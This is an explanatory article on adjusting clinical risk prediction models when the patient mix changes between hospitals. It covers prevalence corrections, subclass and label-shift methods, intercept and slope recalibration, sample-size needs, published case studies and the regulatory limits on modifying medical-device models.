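Adjusting the intercept might help one subgroup in the Cambridge delirium data but probably would not help another. Of 173 patients with liver disease, 41.6% developed delirium, and the model clearly underestimated the risk of those it placed above 18%. None of its ten predictors measures liver function. The model ranked patients with liver disease about as well as it ranked all patients (AUC 0.73), so a higher intercept could help. Staff could not calculate the new intercept from the prevalence formula because the group's prevalence in the original Dutch data is unknown. They would have to fit it to local outcomes, which included only 72 cases of delirium.

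Among the 1,775 sedated patients, 50.2% developed delirium, compared with 13% of the others. The model underestimated the risk for many of the sedated patients, and its AUC among them was only 0.60. Some drop in AUC is expected in this group, since sedation is one of the predictors and cannot separate patients who are all sedated. An offset could raise their average predicted risk to the right level, but it would not help doctors tell which sedated patients were more likely to develop delirium.

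Subgroup offsets also cannot correct for a change in a predictor's weight. Swaminathan and colleagues cite two dementia models that underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones even after researchers had refitted the intercept. The researchers attributed this to the new patients being older, because the associations of body mass index and cholesterol with dementia vary by age.

Subgroup offsets can't solve the severity example either. They require staff to sort patients before diagnosis, which is possible by age but not by the severity of a disease the patient may not have. The route of referral could serve as a rough substitute for severity if specialists send mostly severe cases and other patients refer themselves.

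### Methods that relax the assumption

Machine-learning researchers have proposed several ways to correct for a changed patient mix without outcome data from the new setting. Each relies on a weaker assumption than prior shift.

| Method | What may change | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | Share of patients with the disease | Findings within the diseased and within the non-diseased |
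| Subclass re-estimation | Share of patients in each subtype, diseased or not | Findings within each subtype |
| Sparse joint shift | Prevalence together with a few characteristics | All other findings, among patients with the same characteristics and disease status |
| Generalised label shift | Prevalence and the raw data | Some useful summary of the data, within the diseased and within the non-diseased |

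**Subclass re-estimation** fits the severity example best. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* (2011) assumes that each class consists of several unknown subclasses and that only their proportions change. The method estimates the new proportions from unlabelled data and adjusts the model's outputs without retraining.

In the example, the three subclasses are severe disease, mild disease and no disease. Their shares are 16%, 4% and 80% at the hospital and 1%, 4% and 95% at the clinic. For a patient with the finding, the hospital probabilities are 60%, 6.7% and 33.3%. Multiplying each by the ratio of its clinic share to its hospital share, then dividing by the sum of the three products, gives 7.5%, 13.3% and 79.2%. The first two add up to the correct 21% probability of disease.

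This works because the new shares are known. Suppose the clinic knows only that 12% of its patients have the finding. That is equally consistent with a prevalence of 5% if a fifth of cases are severe, 2.5% if all are severe, or 6.7% if all are mild. The risk for a patient without the finding could be anything from 0.3% to 4.5%, so the clinic could not tell whether it was below the 2% threshold.

If staff counted cases and knew that the prevalence was 5%, they could work out from the 12% that a fifth of cases were severe. But small errors can change this answer a lot. If the finding occurred in 11% of the clinic's non-diseased patients instead of 10%, the same calculation would put the severe share at 58%. A model with many informative findings would do better than this example, which has only one.

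The 2011 method did better than class-level corrections on synthetic data and on classifying remote-sensing images of the ground. Those results are weak evidence of how it would perform on clinical data, where subtypes tend to overlap more than water and forest do. The method also cannot estimate the share of a subtype that was missing from the training data, as COVID-19 was for any sepsis model built before 2020.

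**Sparse joint shift** is the same assumption that the subgroup offsets rely on, but here the method has to find which characteristics have changed and estimate the new prevalence in each subgroup. It can do this without labels by estimating the prevalence within an age group, for example, from the other findings, in the same way as the Rogan-Gladen estimator does for a whole hospital. Chen and colleagues prove that this works if the remaining findings differ enough between the classes, which cannot be guaranteed if more than half of the findings may have shifted. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, Tasche simplifies the condition to requiring that the remaining findings add something to the prediction beyond the characteristics that changed.

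In the COVID-19 simulation, the method of Chen and colleagues correctly identified age as the characteristic that had shifted. It estimated that the model's accuracy would change by 16.7 percentage points, and the actual change was 15.5. A method that assumes prior shift estimated 26.3 points, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6.

The gains were smaller in tests on real changes, which used data on employment, income and insurance, divided by US state or by year. The typical error in the estimated change in accuracy was 2.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the better version of the new method, against 5.2, 3.0 and 2.1 for the prior-shift method. None of these datasets was clinical, and a good estimate of overall accuracy does not guarantee accurate risk estimates for individual patients. The new method did slightly worse than the prior-shift method when only the prevalence had changed,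 and its errors often grew as more characteristics shifted. Tasche also found inconsistencies in the algorithms that might keep them from reaching the best solution.

This assumption also fails in the severity example. Severe disease tends to affect many findings at once, which would leave few stable enough to estimate the prevalence from.

**Generalised label shift** is designed for cases where the disease is the same in both settings but the data look different, for example because the hospitals use different scanners. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, assume that some summary of the data has the same distribution within each class in both settings. They give the example of handwritten digits from two collections, where the images differ but the outlines of the digits might look much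 the same.

Finding a summary that is both stable and useful is difficult. A constant summary always satisfies the assumption, but it gives every patient the same risk. Tachet des Combes and colleagues train a neural network to find a summary that predicts well in the source setting. They also require its overall distribution in the target setting to match the source distribution, reweighted for the new prevalence.

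This match provably guarantees stability within each class if the summary separates the classes perfectly, but clinical risk models rarely do. A further theorem allows for some errors and sets an upper limit on how much the summary's distribution within a class can differ between the settings. In the blood-marker example, with its AUC of 0.86 and a prevalence of 5% at the second hospital, this limit is almost 5 even with a perfect match. The largest possible difference is 1, so the limit rules out nothing. It would fall below 1 only if the classifier's error rates at the two hospitals added up to less than about 5%.

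The method did well on standard image tasks, especially when the class shares differed greatly. But it requires retraining the network on data from both settings, so a hospital that sees only a locked model's outputs cannot use it.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the general case

All of these methods need an assumption because unlabelled data alone cannot determine the risks in a new setting. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the findings have exactly the same distribution in both settings. Any method that uses only the findings will then detect no change, even though the share of patients with the disease at each combination of findings could be anything.

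Tasche constructs a case in which each patient's risk in the target setting is the square of the risk in the source setting. A risk of 40% becomes 16%, and one of 10% becomes 1%. The findings can have the same distribution whether or not the risks have changed in this way.

The test for prior shift described earlier would not detect the problem in the severity example. The finding occurs in 80% of the hospital's diseased patients and 10% of its other patients. It occurs in 12% of the clinic's patients, which is between those two rates, so the test would pass. Staff would then apply the correction and send half of the clinic's cases home.

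## When are local outcome data needed, and how should the model then be updated?

A hospital needs outcomes from local patients whenever it has no independent reason to believe in prior shift, because scores alone cannot establish it. Even with such a reason, it needs some outcomes to check that the corrected risks are right. How it can use them depends mainly on the number of events, meaning how many of the patients had the disease or outcome.

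### Five ways to update a model

In these formulas, *p* is the model's original risk, *p′* is the updated risk, and *a* and *b* are estimated from local outcomes. The event counts are rough judgements based on the evidence below.

| Update | Formula | Error it removes | Error it leaves | Local events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence offset | logit *p′* = logit *p* + logit *t* − logit *s* | Wrong starting odds, under prior shift | Everything else | None if *t* is known, otherwise about 50 |
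| New intercept | logit *p′* = *a* + logit *p* | Wrong average risk, whatever the cause | Predictions too extreme or too cautious | 50 to 100 |
| Intercept and slope | logit *p′* = *a* + *b* logit *p* | Wrong average and wrong spread | Bends in the calibration curve | 100 to 200 or more |
| Flexible recalibration | *p′* = *f*(*p*), where *f* is a rising curve | Bends in the curve | Errors among patients with the same *p* | At least 200 |
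| Re-estimated coefficients | logit *p′* = *a* + *b₁x₁* + *b₂x₂* + … | Changed weights of the predictors | Missing predictors and interactions | Several hundred |

The first four updates use only the model's output, so two patients with the same old risk get the same new risk. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, sorts a model's errors in much the same way, into overall level, spread, bends in the calibration curve, and errors among patients who share a predicted risk, the last of which no recalibration can repair.

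Re-estimating everything might seem the best choice, since it can correct the most. But every extra number is a chance to fit noise. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, tested this trade-off on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They updated it on samples ranging from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 patients with 700, and tested each version on other patients. The simpler updates were preferable. They advise re-estimating coefficients only with fairly large samples, and then pulling the new coefficients part of the way back towards their recalibrated values. (Recalibrating the intercept and slope goes back to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. In 2008, Janssen, Moons and colleagues reported that updating methods improved a clinical model's performance in new patients.)

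### Counting cases or fitting the intercept

A hospital with a random sample of diagnosed patients can either count the cases and put the prevalence into the formula, or run the model on the same patients and fit the intercept. With 1,000 patients at the second hospital in the running example, the standard error of the offset is about 0.145 by counting and 0.159 by fitting. The random error is therefore about 10% larger with fitting, but fitting gets the average risk right without assuming prior shift. If the model's predictions are available for these patients, fitting is usually the better choice.

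Fitting a new intercept and using the prevalence formula can give very different results. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) updated a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent (unlikely to cause harm) and another that predicts death after a brain injury. The table compares the fitted intercepts with what the formula would have given. It also includes a model of child deaths from pneumonia, from *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* (Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues, 2023), and a model of pneumonia after injury, from *A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk* (Kobes, Terpstra and colleagues, 2023). The last two rows come from Ebrahim's tests on real patients. The formula's offsets are new calculations from the published rates.

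| Outcome | Source | Rate, old to new setting | Offset from prevalences | Fitted intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indolent prostate cancer | Vergouwe and colleagues | 20% to 49% | +1.37 | +2.58 |
| Death after brain injury | Vergouwe and colleagues | 23% to 34% | +0.56 | −0.01 |
| Child death from pneumonia | Ogero and colleagues | 3.2% to 8.1% | +0.98 | +0.81 |
| Pneumonia after injury | Kobes and colleagues | 5.6% to 10.6% | +0.70 | about +0.80 |
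| Death or dependency after stroke | Ebrahim | 80% to 55% | −1.19 | −1.1 to −1.5 |
| Death from sepsis | Ebrahim | 4.9% to 19% | +1.52 | +1.2 to +1.5 |

The formula comes fairly close in four of the six cases. In the brain-injury study, it would have multiplied everyone's odds by 1.75 when the average predicted risk was already right. The new patients were more likely to die, but the model's predictions already reflected this through the patients' findings, as under covariate shift. In the prostate study, the formula would have multiplied the odds by four when they needed multiplying by 13. The model's predictions for the new men seem to have been lower on average than in the original clinics, even though indolent cancer was more than twice as common. The six cases are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often the formula fails, but they are enough to show that a hospital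 cannot tell whether the formula will work from the two rates alone.

### How many events are enough?

In the running example, an intercept fitted on 50 events could easily make everyone's odds 30% too high or too low.

Estimating the slope requires more data. The same regression measures the calibration slope and recalibrates the model, so guidance on validation studies also indicates how well a hospital could estimate *b*. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports simulations of a perfectly calibrated model for diagnosing blood clots in deep veins. The 95% confidence interval for the slope averaged 0.46 in width with about 100 events (for example, from 0.77 to 1.23) and 0.33 with about 200.

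Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005), in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, proposed the common rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 events and 100 non-events. Others recommend 200 of each for calibration curves. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call such rules a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. They simulated 100 validations of a correct model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from zero to about 30%. A hospital that recalibrated to one of those curves would make a correct model less accurate.

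Their tailored calculation for the same COVID-19 model requires 949 patients. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* reports that, for this model, estimating the ratio of observed to expected events with the chosen precision requires 182 events, while estimating the calibration slope requires 408. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025), a worked example needs 1,056 patients by the standard method and 1,181 by a method that allows for uncertainty about how the model will perform in a new region. In both papers' examples, the calibration slope determines the total sample size.

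Choosing a sample size is harder when the coefficients are re-estimated. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* gives a minimum of 752 patients, with 53 deaths, for developing a model with seven predictors. Even at that size, individual predictions varied noticeably when the researchers redeveloped the model on resampled data. In the prostate study, re-estimating seven coefficients from 136 events gave an expected calibration slope in new patients of only 0.86, compared with 1.01 for the original model. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* proposes simulating the planned update at several sample sizes. It also offers a faster approximation, but this works best with many events per predictor, which a hospital with few cases seldom has.

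Vergouwe and colleagues offer a procedure for choosing among the updates once the outcome data have been collected. The hospital first tests whether the fully re-estimated model fits significantly better than the original, and keeps the original if it does not. Otherwise, it compares the re-estimated model with the version that has a new intercept, and then with the version that has a new intercept and slope. It uses the first version that does not fit significantly worse than the re-estimated model. For the prostate model, the procedure selected the new intercept, which avoided the overfitting.

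With large samples, however, the procedure can select a complicated update for a tiny gain. In 2,019 feverish children, a model of serious bacterial infection had a calibration slope of 0.96 and a calibration intercept of −0.18. The procedure selected re-estimating all 12 coefficients, but this raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.77, so a hospital might reasonably keep the old coefficients.

### A slope that no constant can correct

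The trauma model shows what errors can remain after the intercept is updated. Developers in Memphis built it to predict pneumonia in injured patients on ventilators, using eight findings such as level of consciousness, chest injuries and blood transfusions. Kobes and colleagues tested it on 809 patients at a Dutch trauma centre. It ranked the patients by risk well, with an AUC of 0.83, but the average predicted risk was 6.4%, while 10.6% of them developed pneumonia.

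A new intercept closed that gap. (Kobes and colleagues give the new intercept as 0.80, up from −3.08, but 0.80 is almost certainly the amount added, because an intercept of 0.80 would multiply everyone's odds by about 48.) The calibration slope stayed at 0.61. If one patient's predicted odds of pneumonia were ten times another's, the actual odds were only about four times as high, and adding a constant to the intercept cannot correct that mismatch. High predictions had already looked too high, and the new intercept raised them further.

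Part of the gap came from a change in the outcome. The original model predicted only ventilator-associated pneumonia, whereas the Dutch team counted every pneumonia that began in hospital. Ventilator-associated pneumonia affected 6.2% of the Dutch patients, close to the 5.6% in Memphis, so the prevalence offset for that outcome would be about 0.1 instead of 0.7.

Kobes and colleagues also re-estimated the coefficients. Calibration improved, but they measured it in the same 809 patients they had used for the re-estimation, 86 of whom had pneumonia. Emergency abdominal surgery multiplied the odds of pneumonia by 6.5 in the original model and by 0.42 in the new one, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 1.58. Only 26 patients had this surgery. They could not estimate a coefficient for penetrating injuries because none of the 23 patients with such an injury developed pneumonia. The 86 cases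 were enough to show that the slope was wrong but too few to determine each predictor's weight.

A partial revision can work better when staff know what has changed. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, adapted a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They knew that two predictors had changed over time and that their hospital also treated outpatients, who were missing from the original data. Their update shrank most coefficients by about a fifth, cut the one for inhaled anaesthetics by about half, and added one for outpatient surgery. The calibration slope rose from 0.57 to 1.00 and the AUC from 0.62 to 0.68.

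Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, automate a similar compromise. They keep the original model's log-odds and add a correction for each predictor, with a penalty that shrinks most of the corrections to zero:

*logit p′ = logit p + δ₀ + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …*

In intensive-care patients with acute kidney failure, of whom only 75 died, a regression trained on that group alone had an AUC of 0.81. The general model and the adapted one both reached 0.84, so the gain came from the larger dataset, and adaptation did not improve the ranking of patients. Xu and colleagues report that the adapted models were better calibrated than the general ones, which is the more relevant benefit here.

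### Child deaths in Kenyan hospitals

Ogero and colleagues had far more data than most hospitals could collect. They used data from 30,343 children admitted to 20 Kenyan hospitals from 2014 to 2018 to update RISC-Malawi, a model that predicts death in children admitted with pneumonia. They tested the updated model on 20,326 children admitted to the same hospitals from 2019 to 2021.

Before the update, the calibration intercept was 0.81 and the slope was 1.04, so the predicted risks were much too low but their spread was nearly right. Changing only the model's intercept improved the calibration intercept as expected, but the researchers judged that the slope needed adjusting too. After both were adjusted, the calibration intercept in the later children was 0.13 and the slope was 1.08, slightly further from 1 than before the update. Adjusting the intercept alone would therefore probably have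 worked almost as well.

The team concludes that none of its four updated models was perfectly calibrated, because none had an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1. That standard is too strict, because an intercept of 0.13 means that a child with a predicted risk of 10% has a true risk of about 11%, a difference that would rarely change a decision. A more serious limitation is that 68% of the records used for the update had missing values, which the team filled in statistically.

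### Recalibrating on 100 or 500 patients

Ebrahim's simulation study, registered in October 2026 before the main run, tested how much small local samples help. Ebrahim developed models on 200 to 3,000 simulated patients and recalibrated them on 100 or 500 others. The true risks were known, so Ebrahim could measure the average gap between predicted and true risk. The models were a penalised logistic regression and three tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on simulated tables of data.

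Re-estimating the intercept, or both the intercept and slope, on 500 local patients left calibration about the same or slightly better in models developed on 500 patients. Calibration improved greatly only where it was originally poor. For example, the average error of a logistic regression developed on 200 patients with an event rate of 3% fell from 1.9 to 0.8 percentage points.

Every kind of recalibration on 100 local patients worsened the models developed on 500 patients. In one case with a 10% event rate, adjusting the intercept and slope raised the average error from 1.5 to 3.5 points, which is unsurprising because 100 patients at that rate include only about ten events. Isotonic regression, the flexible method, did worst with both 100 and 500 patients.

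The local patients in these simulations came from the same population as the development patients, so there was no change in prevalence to correct. The results therefore measure how much error recalibrating adds to a model that does not need it. For models developed on 3,000 patients, recalibrating the intercept and slope on 500 more usually added between 0.4 and 1.1 points.

Recalibration clearly helped in the two real datasets where the event rate changed a lot. Adjusting the intercept and slope on 500 local patients cut the average error from 20–22 points to about 2 in the stroke data, and from 12–14 points to about 3 in the sepsis data. Using 100 patients helped less. Ebrahim treats these results as exploratory because the real-data analysis departed from the registered plan. Still, the contrast is so big that it seems safe to conclude that recalibrating on 500 patients is worthwhile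 only when the error is large.

Ebrahim also tested whether a hospital can use a statistical test to detect when recalibration has not been enough. The rule was to adjust the model's intercept and slope if a standard test (the Cox test) detected miscalibration, and to flag the model if Ebrahim's own test, EDGE, still detected it afterwards. About 87% of the flags were correct, meaning that the average error still exceeded 1.5 points (or 0.45 points at an event rate of 3%). Of the models that were recalibrated and not flagged, only 47% to 52% were adequately calibrated. A hospital should therefore act on a flag, but the absence of one is weak evidence that recalibration was enough.

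### Should a hospital find the cause first?

Swaminathan and colleagues object to "reflexive recalibration", adjusting a model as soon as it looks miscalibrated without asking why. They imagine a model of cancer recurrence that fits hospital A but not hospital B, because the pathologists at the two hospitals grade tumours differently. If B is about to adopt A's grading method, the original model will fit B after the switch and the recalibrated one will not. If B's method is unusual, other hospitals that copy its recalibrated model will get worse predictions than before.

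Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that every hospital can validate every model. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive-care unit, and many of the units have fewer than five beds. If such a unit admits 250 patients a year and 10% of them die, it would need four years to record 100 deaths, and by then its patients and treatments may have changed. It is also unclear what counts as local, since patients in two parts of one city may differ more than patients in two countries.

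Youssef, Pencina and colleagues took the opposite view in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, arguing that recurring local validation should replace external validation of medical AI. The Kenyan data give this some support, because a single validation elsewhere would not have revealed that the updated model began to underestimate risk again in the same 20 hospitals. Between the two periods, mortality there rose from 8.1% to 9.6%, and the share of children with severely low oxygen rose from 13% to 24%.

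The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because regular checks find errors and knowing the cause helps staff choose the remedy. Investigating first makes most sense when somebody may have changed how the hospital measures a finding or records the outcome, as in the trauma study, because adjusting the model would then hide the problem. But an investigation takes time, and using a temporary intercept, labelled as such, seems better than continuing to show doctors odds that are 13 times too low in the meantime. Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration itself, and they accept that even a partial understanding of the cause is useful.

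A prevalence correction can also be applied reflexively. The formula assumes that prior shift caused the error, and entering a new prevalence just because the average prediction looks wrong leaves that assumption unchecked.

### What to check after a prevalence correction

The most useful order starts with the checks that need the fewest events.

1. Compare the average corrected risk with the observed rate. If the corrected risks of 1,000 patients at the second hospital add up to 50 expected cases, chance alone would usually produce between 38 and 62. A larger gap calls for a fitted intercept, after checking the prevalence figure and the definition of the disease.
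2. Estimate the slope. With 50 events, a perfectly calibrated model could easily show a slope of 0.7 or 1.3, so only a large departure from 1 means much. A slope like the trauma model's 0.61 needs more than an offset.
3. Plot the calibration curve once there are about 200 events. Average and slope can both look right while the curve bends. In Ebrahim's simulation, a test of the average alone detected 66% of models with an average error of five points, compared with about 98% for the Cox test and EDGE.
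4. Repeat the first check in groups that matter clinically, such as age bands, routes of referral and patients with severe or mild disease. In the severity example, errors of this kind cancelled out in the average.
5. Calculate net benefit at the threshold doctors use, and compare it with treating everyone and treating no one.
6. Keep monitoring, and keep a record of each prevalence and offset used. Otherwise staff could correct the same change twice.

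Accurate risk predictions may still not improve care. In a randomised trial of the nausea model, Kappen and colleagues showed predicted risks to one group of anaesthetists. Those anaesthetists gave more preventive drugs than the others, but their patients had no less nausea. In a later before-and-after study, each risk came with a treatment recommendation, and nausea became less common.

If high-risk patients get more preventive treatment, fewer of them will have the outcome, and the model will appear to overestimate their risk. Lowering the predictions to match could lead doctors to withdraw the treatment that was working. Staff should therefore record which treatments followed each prediction, and check whether any fall in the outcome rate came from a change in the patients or in their care.

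### Changing a regulated model

If the model is a regulated medical device, the hospital or the manufacturer may not be free to add an offset. In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. The agency's guidance for AI-enabled software covers changes that differ between sites. A prevalence offset should suit such a plan, because the manufacturer can state the formula, the permitted range of prevalences and the checks in advance.

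Under Article 16 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a marketed device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A hospital that altered the displayed risks on its own could therefore take on those duties. It would be safer for the manufacturer to include local prevalence as an input, as the web application for *ARMD-Predict* does, and to validate the model across the range that users may enter, so that entering a local figure is part of the device's intended use.
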